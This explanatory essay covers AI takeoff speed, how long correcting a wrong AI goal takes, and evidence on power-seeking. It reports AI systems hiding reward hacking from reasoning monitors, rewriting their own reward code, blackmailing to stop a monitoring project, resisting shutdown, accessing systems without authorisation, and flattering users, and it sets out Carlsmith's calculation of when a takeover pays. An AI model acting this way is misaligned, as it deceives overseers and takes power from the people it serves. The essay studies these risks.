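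In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, whether AI progress would accelerate sharply. The question was about effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

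Those figures now look low. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have so far risen steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. If they still do, METR's finding about Anthropic means that the growth rate at Anthropic had already roughly doubled by October 2026, with more than three years to go. But the estimate is uncertain and covers only one company.

People inside AI companies generally expect rapid progress. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In an Anthropic survey, 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Company staff know more about unreleased models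 than outsiders do, but they also have incentives to believe in their own work.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both groups answered in April and May, before several of the results described above.

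The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. Clark's requires AI to master one kind of work, while the institute's requires it to master every non-physical profession, so a single occupation that is hard for AI could delay it for years. Clark's forecast and the experts' date of 2050 could both be right, but only if AI that could build its own successors still needed about twenty years to master the remaining professions, which would not be a fast takeoff.

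## Could people correct the goal in time?

If the forecasts of rapid progress are right, people may have only months to correct a wrong goal. They have to notice the fault, diagnose its cause, make a fix, and then replace every copy of the system that matters. The time this takes is the correction lag. AI could make some steps much faster, but others depend on evidence that nobody has thought to examine, or on people's consent.

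### What each step involves

A company can take months to notice a problem with its AI, even when the evidence is on its own computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts had already found the other three, but it missed a set of transcripts that included the January one. Anthropic came across that set while collecting material for METR.

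Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other incident as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years, so AI can make finding incidents much faster once people know what to look for and where. The seven-month delay happened because nobody had looked in the right place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, mentions a longer delay, an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) that the company had missed. Using Claude to search Claude's own records works only if the copies doing the search report what they find.

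People can agree about what happened and still disagree about why. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms which says that Anthropic later walked this back. The two explanations call for different repairs. If the misconfigured connection was the whole problem, engineers can disconnect the test computers. If the model was too willing to break into real systems, they have to retrain it. AI systems could test many explanations at once, but the company and its regulators would still have to accept the answer.

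AI can probably speed up the repair more than any other step, because repair is mostly writing code, preparing data and running training. Checking the repair may take longer. If a police AI system suppresses crime reports only when the annual figures are due, a week-long test could miss the problem.

Whether a developer can replace a model that has the wrong goal depends on who holds the copies. A company can change a model on its own servers within a day or so, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. An army or a hospital might also refuse a new version until it had done its own tests, even if the old version was faulty.

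### What a six-month lag costs

If capability doubles every D months and a correction takes L months, then during the correction capability grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table applies this to a correction that takes six months. Its last column measures capability by the length of task a system can complete, starting from a task that takes a person one eight-hour day.

| Capability doubles every | Growth in six months | Length of task at the end |
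|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | About 14 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | About 25 hours |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 512 hours, or about three working months |

This table is an illustration, not a forecast. The middle row uses METR's latest measured pace on software tasks, and the other two rows are assumptions. Nobody knows how long the correction would take, and the doubling time would probably change during a takeoff.

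Engineers design a fix for the system in which they found the fault. If capability has grown 1.8-fold by the time they install the fix, it has a fair chance of still working. If capability has grown 64-fold, that system may no longer be in use, and its successors may have abilities that the engineers never tested. If capability doubles every month, the engineers would have to finish the whole correction within 26 days to keep growth to 1.8-fold.

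Only the ratio of L to D matters, so halving the pace of development helps as much as halving the correction lag. A company that stops training when it finds a fault can take as long as it needs to fix it, provided its rivals also stop or are far behind. Companies are reluctant to promise to stop. Mowshowitz reproduced Nathan Calvin's criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Competition gives every company a similar reason to avoid such commitments.

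### How often people would have to update the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed proxy can lead to unlimited loss, and also worked out when regular updates prevent it. In their model with updates, people check the state of the world at fixed intervals and can then keep the robot's proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

Inspections alone don't guarantee safety, because before the first one, a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of something the proxy leaves out in return for a tiny gain on the proxy. The only safe choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up other things only as far as its gains on the proxy require.

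People should then build each proxy from whatever matters most at the time. For each thing they value, they compare how much a little more of it would be worth with how much of the available resources it would use, and they include the things with the highest ratios. Near the starting point, any gain on such a proxy is a real gain. Let r be how far the world can move before that stops being true. If the robot changes the world at a speed of at most v, and people update the proxy at intervals of t, outcomes are certain to keep improving as long as

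v × t < r

A robot that works ten times as fast therefore needs updates ten times as often.

Their example of a recommendation system shows what happens when an update comes late. Suppose the starting amounts and the limit on resources are the same as before, and an efficient system raises revenue and engagement, the only amounts in its proxy, by 1 each per month. The true value is the sum of all four amounts.

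| Month | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

The best time to update the goal would be after three months. A month's delay would lower the true value only slightly, and someone watching the total might mistake the drop for an ordinary fluctuation. A second month of delay would erase the remaining gains, and about two days later, diversity and well-being would reach zero and the true value would drop to about 14. If the system worked ten times as fast, all of this would happen in 15 days. People who reviewed the proxy once a month would find that a site that was fine at the last review had since lost everything the proxy left out.

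The model optimistically assumes that people see the true state of the world at every inspection. A real company would instead see revenue figures and a survey of well-being, which are themselves proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot does not hinder the updates. This assumption fails in Christiano's 2021 story once the AI systems control the sensors, however often people check the readings.

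### How far small fixes go

Clarke and Martin use "hackability" to mean how far people can correct AI systems with small fixes, such as more sensors, closer oversight or an adjusted reward. The term is unrelated to reward hacking or breaking into computers. If alignment is highly hackable, people can keep patching systems until they are safe. If it isn't hackable at all, patches fail early and visibly, while the systems are still weak, and the resulting accidents may persuade people to slow down.

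They think the most dangerous case lies between these two, where small fixes work on weak systems but stop working on strong ones. Each successful fix gives people the confidence to deploy more systems and hand over more decisions. They expect current methods to lead to this case, because developers train systems to make the world look good to human judges, and a strong enough system can mislead those judges.

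Hackability matters most when takeoff is slow. In the "brain in a box" scenarios, a single system becomes superintelligent too quickly for anyone to try a series of fixes, so it doesn't matter whether they would have worked. Clarke and Martin suggest that the automated companies in the flash economy might be fairly easy to correct, but that people might never install the fix in most of them, because the companies multiply too quickly and governments hesitate to interfere.

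Warning shots mainly help people notice the fault sooner. If a correction would normally take six months, including two to notice the fault, an accident that made the fault obvious on the first day would save those two months. The other four would remain unless the accident also frightened people into working faster. Clarke and Martin think AI would inspire the kind of restraint that nuclear weapons did only if people had seen a smaller version of the disaster, the harm followed quickly from the decision that caused it, and people were sure of the danger beforehand. A wrong goal that produces good results for a year meets none of these conditions.

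An accident can also be too large to serve as a warning. In one of Clarke and Martin's scenarios, AI advisers mislead a government into terrible policies and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone stops them. The faults might be easy to fix, but the damage is so great that nobody ever fixes them.

Training meant to stop a model from misbehaving can even remove the signs of misbehaviour while the misbehaviour continues. In October 2026 Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or reward hacking, was accidentally extended to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent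 more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features reliably indicate the number of hacks, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading that reasoning would have concluded that it was working well. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

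### Three automated systems that went wrong

People have already had to correct automated systems that did damage faster than anyone could follow. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. US regulators traced the crash to an investment company's program for selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to account for 9 per cent of trading volume, whatever the price, with volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. When high-speed traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though few people wanted to buy.

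In the flash crash of May 2010, nearly $1 trillion of share value disappeared for a few minutes. An automatic five-second pause stopped the fall in futures by giving buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators approved new trading halts for individual shares of large companies within five weeks, but took nearly five months to publish their diagnosis. In 2015 prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. The exchanges began replacing the first set of halts with a better one in 2013. On one morning in August 2015, the new system produced more than 1,200 halts, which made some funds harder to price.

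The trading pause worked without anyone diagnosing the problem because it was already in place and started automatically. This supports the automatic cut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But every futures trade went through an exchange that could stop it, and the selling program did nothing to avoid the pause. Traders also had a good idea of what the shares were really worth, and the exchanges could cancel trades afterwards. If an AI system were acting across an economy, people would have no single place to pause its actions, and many could not be undone.

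Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such cut-off on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a signal that had once switched this function on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without keeping track of which ones had already been filled. In 45 minutes Knight made about 4 million trades that it didn't want and lost more than $460 million. Investors had to rescue the firm a few days later.

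Knight Capital left one of its eight servers out of a software update. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the resulting error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, engineers guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those seven then malfunctioned in the same way as the eighth.

Knight's problem was easy in some ways. The loss was visible and growing by about $10 million a minute, it fell on the firm that could stop it, and the firm owned all eight servers. The people harmed by an AI company's wrong goal may not be able to correct it. The faulty function was also far simpler than an AI system and couldn't adapt to the engineers' efforts to stop it. The engineers' mistake came from haste and confusion, which a fast takeoff would also produce.

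The most relevant case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. By 27 April the company had accepted there was a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction took roughly five days from the start of the release.

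OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some of its testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard tests and a trial with users had gone well. None of those tests measured flattery. OpenAI published no estimate of the harm.

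Correcting the fault in five days is encouraging. Even in a takeoff with capability doubling every month, capability would grow only about 12 per cent in that time. But OpenAI could act so quickly because it had a good earlier version to go back to, it controlled every copy, and users could easily see the flattery. During a software intelligence explosion, the earlier version might have the same wrong goal in a milder form, and going back would mean giving up months of progress. Some users also liked GPT-4o enough that it became difficult to replace. When OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, they protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers.

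### Simple mistakes

The scenarios of Christiano, Critch and Yudkowsky mostly involve reasonably competent people who face a very hard problem. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argued that researchers spend too little time on failures caused by extreme incompetence. One of Kendiukhov's examples is a training run at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever people rated worst. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon answered every prompt with it. Because the team was asleep during the run, they noticed the problem only after it had finished.

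The goal in this training run was completely wrong, rather than a proxy that differed subtly from what people want. The raters saw the results all night but had no way to stop the run. The researchers reported the error in 2019 and suggested letting any rater halt training, as any worker on a Toyota production line can halt the line.

A small model that writes obscene text for one night does little damage, and a fault this obvious would be hard to miss today. Less obvious mistakes still happen at leading companies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from Anthropic's August assessment, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, exposing models' written reasoning to grading, and letting unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic found and disclosed these mistakes, as a working correction process should.

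Kendiukhov's argument suggests that the correction lag could be longer than the time good engineers would need to repair a system. An estimate based only on repair time leaves out the nights when nobody is watching, the unread emails and the forgotten eighth server. Such oversights are also the easiest mistakes to prevent, since checking that an update has reached every server doesn't require solving alignment.

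### Whether AI can do the correcting

People's chance of correcting the goal may depend less on calendar time than on how much useful work they can get done before the point of no return. If AI systems also do safety research, a month during a takeoff might contain as much safety work as a year does now, and an eight-month takeoff would contain eight years' worth. Shulman's and Christiano's hopes of using AI for alignment research both depend on safety work speeding up in this way.

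The reply is persuasive for diagnosis and repair, because AI can do most of that work. Suppose a six-month correction takes one month to notice the fault, two to diagnose it, two to repair it and one to replace the copies. If AI makes diagnosis and repair ten times as fast, the whole correction takes 2.4 months. If capability doubles every month, it grows about 5-fold during the correction instead of 64-fold.

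After that, better AI researchers help much less. Even if diagnosis and repair took no time, noticing the problem and replacing the system would still take two months, during which capability would grow fourfold. If progress sped up so that capability doubled every two weeks, it would grow 16-fold in that time. The AI labour that shortens the correction also speeds up the takeoff, but it doesn't shorten the steps that depend on people.

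People can shorten those steps by preparing for them. The five-second pause in 2010 and the earlier version of GPT-4o were ready before anyone needed them. Governments and companies could likewise agree in advance who may order a model's withdrawal and on what evidence. Institutions make such preparations at their usual pace, so most of the work has to happen before the takeoff starts.

AI's safety work also has to be useful, and people have to be able to tell good work from work that merely improves the measurements. The capability tests that AI models designed for METR were no use to its staff. Safety work could also make a model worse. If a thousand AI researchers had been looking for ways to reduce open talk of shortcuts, they might have found Google's penalty within hours, and the company would have had a model that cheated more and admitted it less.

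METR estimated that AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, while Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though AI was taking over some parts of it. Either the speedup differs between the companies or the two results measured it differently. Neither result is specifically about safety research, and a company that can run a fixed number of AI researchers has to choose how many work on safety.

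### How much time is left

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

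Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, so a deeper investigation might have found stronger or weaker safeguards. Limited capability was already part of the case in October 2025, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on it in part to examine Anthropic's claim that two earlier models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

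Safety that depends on models being weak shrinks as they improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would have to be eight times as capable as today's, or three doublings ahead, to cause a catastrophe. People would have 21 months if capability doubled every seven months and about 11 months at METR's measured pace, enough in either case for a six-month correction. If capability doubled every month, they would have only three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, even a steady trend would be a poor guide to the time remaining.

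Outside reviewers also need time. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. At the pace METR has measured, capability would have doubled in the nearly four months between 15 July and the review.

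## How this differs from a deliberate takeover

Correcting AI systems takes longer, and may fail, if they work against the correction. In a deliberate takeover they would have every reason to do so, because they have planned to seize power. A system with the wrong goal may just keep doing its work, and people may lose control because they have given it too much of that work. The table compares the two failures in their simplest forms.

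| | Wrong goal, no plan to take over | Deliberate takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What the systems aim at | A flawed version of what people asked for, such as less reported crime | Power over people, usually as a means to some other goal |
| How power changes hands | People delegate decisions until few are left for them to make | AI systems seize it by force, theft, threats or deception |
| Whether intentions are hidden | There may be nothing to hide, though the results can mislead people | Yes, until the systems expect to succeed |
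| Warning signs | Good figures alongside bad experiences, and frauds that audits uncover | Few, perhaps a failed attempt or interference with monitoring |
| Point of no return | Hard to date, because people lose influence by degrees | When the systems can defeat any attempt to regain control |
| Remedies | Better measures, regular changes to the goal, limits on delegation, less competitive pressure | Restricted access, strong security, monitoring, and training that gives the systems better motives |

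Few of the published scenarios fit neatly into one column.

### The cause and the path

In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe by what went wrong in training and by how that led to disaster.

Training can go wrong through bad feedback or bad generalisation. The team defines feedback as good if it rewards exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI would do, so a police system rewarded for suppressing crime reports has received bad feedback. Generalisation is bad if a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, like the agent that ran to the coin's old position. These causes correspond roughly to outer and inner misalignment, and one system can have both. The labels are crude, since a single badly graded example among millions would count as bad feedback even if it had no effect on the system.

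A wrong training objective is a cause of disaster, and a takeover by power-seeking systems is one path to it, so the same catastrophe can involve both. Another path runs through many interacting systems that people depend on and can't easily stop, as in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Five of the accounts the team examined combined bad feedback with bad generalisation and ended in power-seeking, as did the team's own most likely scenario.

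One reader was surprised that the DeepMind team expected the AI to deceive people as part of a plan. The reader argued that training on human ratings already rewards answers that mislead the raters, so disaster doesn't require a plan to deceive, and that a story with fewer assumptions should be more likely. One of the researchers replied, personally guessing the odds at about 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe caused by misalignment would involve explicit deception.

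Another reader doubted that misleading answers alone could cause a catastrophe, because a language model that deceived everyone it talked to would do no further harm without some larger aim. The objector answered that companies would put AI in charge of large parts of the economy because it was profitable, and that the systems that misled people most profitably would spread. This answer is reasonable for a slow transition, but in a fast takeoff companies would have less time to hand over the economy, so a catastrophe would be more likely to require a system that acted on a plan.

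The objector also pointed out that people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. Training might likewise give an AI misleading habits even if the AI never reasons about deception. A search of its reasoning for hidden intentions would then find nothing.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) saw something like this when they trained 11 small language models on the approval of simulated users (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*). Half of the users wanted support for a bad idea, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, or for their own political views. The others were more cautious or open-minded. The models could earn high rewards safely, for instance with a friendlier tone, but some learned to encourage the users who wanted encouragement while giving the cautious ones sensible advice. An inspector who wrote like a cautious user would have missed most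 of the harm, even though nobody had given the models anything to conceal.

The effect of model size depended on the test. When models played a life coach and had notes describing the user's weaknesses, larger models exploited vulnerable users less than smaller ones did (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In two tests where models had to infer those weaknesses from the user's writing, larger models exploited vulnerable users more (0.81 and 0.72). A developer who had tested only the life coach might have concluded that larger models were safer.

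### Wrong goals that end in force

Critch's flash economy ends with well-defended factories and with lethal drones threatening some heads of state, though no system in it starts with a plan to rule anyone. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* also ends with the use of force. In both stories, the AI systems have the wrong goal from the beginning and seize power later, because people have become an obstacle to that goal.

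In the first part of *What failure looks like*, AI systems don't need to seize power because people keep handing it to them. Clarke and Martin describe these systems as at least as capable of carrying out long plans as those in the other scenarios. If Shulman was right about robotic armies, even this story would eventually involve AI systems that could overpower people.

The two failures are therefore easier to tell apart by when the systems begin to work against people than by whether force appears. In the flash economy, a government that acted in the first few months would face brokers with no weapons and no reason to expect a fight. In a deliberate takeover, the system might have prepared for government intervention from the start.

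Critch also describes a disaster that fits neither column. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if attacked. One country's detection system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version computers retaliate automatically, and in another people retaliate because they believe the report. The war kills everyone, although no AI system sought or gained power.

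### How one failure can become the other

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains how training on an imperfect goal could produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Once AI systems understand the world well enough, one that cares only about influence will also score well, because doing so leads people to give it more responsibility. Its scores would look the same as those of a system that shared people's aims.

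Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal that designers intend is a narrow target. But developers improve systems in small steps, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

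Influence-seeking behavior could be difficult to remove from AI systems. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Monitors would have to understand more than the systems they watch, and if the monitors were also AI systems, the same training could make them seek influence.

People might still see occasional failures. Christiano imagines an automated company that disappears with the money, or a police system that seizes resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. Officials might not know whether the police system was resisting because a replacement would let the crime figures rise, or because it had kept the figures low only as a way to gain power. Christiano wrote that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy breaking down completely and a system not pursuing the proxy at all.

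Eventually society depends on so many AI systems that it could not recover if they failed together. Until then, an influence-seeking system has a reason to behave well, because people would replace it if it didn't. That reason disappears once people can no longer restore order. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failing systems disrupt others and the failures spread. People would then be left with powerful systems they could not remove. They could also lose control quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

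Clarke and Martin expect the point of no return to come sooner in this story than in the first part of Christiano's essay, because influence-seeking systems don't have to keep the world looking good. Each system would need even less ability if they all had similar goals or cooperated well.

In a fast takeoff, copies of a single model might do a company's research, run its computer security and check one another's work. If the model had learned to seek influence, nearly all the copies would seek it too, and the company would have few independent systems to fall back on.

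### When seizing power would pay

A police system might resist being switched off, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it recognizes that it can't keep reported crime low while it is off. It has a similar reason to stop officials from changing its goal, and to acquire more computers and money. A system that makes paperclips has the same reasons. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed. Very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims because power helps with almost any goal.

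Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, made the argument more precise by considering an agent whose goal is unknown, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose one option leads to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose later between outcomes B and C. The agent's favourite is B or C two times out of three, and in those cases it prefers the second option. If there were 100 outcomes and one option kept 99 of them open, the agent would prefer that option 99 times out of 100.

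Most real choices are less clear. Controlling a bank and controlling a power station make different outcomes possible, so which gives an agent more power depends on what it wants. Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can cover every choice, which limits how much the argument can predict. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because that power would let it bring about almost any outcome. The argument is therefore strongest for a single system that has pulled far ahead of everyone else, as in Bostrom's version of a fast takeoff.

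The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual arguments fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The fact that power is useful doesn't show that an AI would pursue it, let alone so far that humanity permanently lost control. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous.

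Thorstad also doubts that advanced AI would have a goal so crude that it ignored everything else. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is decent evidence that language models understand why the plan is wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do after intensive training on a flawed reward. Many of Vaid's agents cheated despite clear instructions not to.

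Thorstad is right to ask how far an AI would go, and some people who worry about takeovers agree that the question needs a better answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith admits that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to seek power in a dangerous way:

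- It can make plans and carry them out, and it considers seizing power as one of its options.
- It cares about results far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. Stolen computing power is of little use to a system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes.
- It prefers the attempt to its best alternative, once it has taken everything it cares about into account.

Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet the conditions on planning and on caring about future results, because they want AI that can complete a week-long project or help a business grow for five years. A fast takeoff might also shorten the time a system needs to gain power, so even fairly short-term goals could become dangerous. He is less sure whether a system would prefer to attempt to gain power.

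His reasoning about that choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds, V the value the system places on success, c how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, F the value of failure, and N the value of carrying on as normal. The attempt is worthwhile if

p(V − c) + (1 − p)F > N

Suppose the system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and carrying on as normal at 90. It dislikes lying and violence, so c is 20. A takeover would be worth only 80 even if it were certain to succeed, so the system leaves people in charge. Now suppose it becomes capable enough to find a method it hardly minds, with c at 2, and to succeed 95 per cent of the time. The attempt is now worth about 93, so the system goes ahead, even though its goals haven't changed.

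This helps explain why so many arguments about deliberate takeovers involve a fast takeoff. When a takeover attempt might fail, people can discourage an AI in several ways, such as making failure worse for it or training it to dislike deception. If the AI could easily succeed in many ways, the risk of failure would do little to deter it, and it could probably find a method that avoids whatever it dislikes. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough for it to try. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in this position after a fast takeoff.

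Carlsmith doesn't think this is certain, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist. The company's earlier models might have spent months improving its security and looking for flaws in its monitoring, and rival companies would have strong systems too. But people who depend on some AI systems to restrain others could lose control if the systems joined forces, or if each separately stopped obeying. Carlsmith thinks this wider danger will be much harder to avoid than a single system becoming able to take over alone.

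### From cheating in training to blackmail

A wrong goal might also lead to power-seeking without any such calculation. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an openly available model, and looked for ways to prevent it.

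The model received 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. The instructions mentioned ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In the training runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end.

Jose and Stastny then looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, a company was about to install a monitoring system that could detect misaligned AI, and the model had information that it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the project. In another, the model worked as a trading assistant at a firm that planned to expand its AI trading if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model had an opportunity to frame a manager. An automated auditor also tested the model in many other conversations.

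Misaligned behaviour increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny attribute this to an association the model already had between cheating and other bad behaviour. If they are right, bad feedback on a narrow task can make an AI more willing to attack its overseers, even if nobody rewards it for that. The two columns of the table are therefore linked, because training on a wrong goal produced some of the behaviour people fear in a takeover.

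A simple change to the training instructions, called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the spread. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but it scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so the method may not work everywhere.

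To prepare the model before it learned to cheat, they also trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model seemed to accept this idea, speaking well of reward hacking and defending its view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

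A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it. This is another reason not to rely on GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours. If companies use AI to shape the motives of their next model, the preparation might seem to have worked until further training showed otherwise. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the wider misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

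The experiment doesn't show that a wrong goal usually leads to a takeover. Its scenarios gave the model an obvious opportunity to do wrong, and blackmailing a fictional colleague is far easier than defeating a government. The model also learned to cheat partly because its instructions explained how.

### How strong the evidence for a takeover is

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that an AI would need to escape human control by seeking power. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured what it was meant to, how fully it did so, and whether its results would apply in real use. They then judged the evidence for eight properties.

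| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Acting autonomously on goals | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing an unintended goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
| Deceiving people strategically | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative |
| Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

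The assessment judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The assessment also did not estimate how the eight properties would combine.

The reward hacking studies include another link between a wrong goal and a takeover. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly open to cheating. The models then sometimes rewrote the code that calculated their own rewards, although they had not been trained to do so. They did this less than 1 per cent of the time, but later training against cheating did not eliminate it.

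The evidence on resisting shutdown is harder to interpret. One study tested 16 models in situations where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been trying to survive, or it might have treated the situation as a puzzle with only one solution.

The judgement on situational awareness, in the last row of the table, matters most for whether a system could carry out a secret plan, because a system that can't detect when people are watching can't reliably hide from them. The strongest of the six studies found little sign of this ability. But the judgement depended on how strictly the raters scored the studies, and the studies covered only models available up to mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

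Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI could escape would require giving it a real chance to escape, which responsible researchers would not do. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so they may have included too many striking positive results. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found the evidence for extreme forms of misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". Three years later, the evidence included many more experiments but was still inconclusive.

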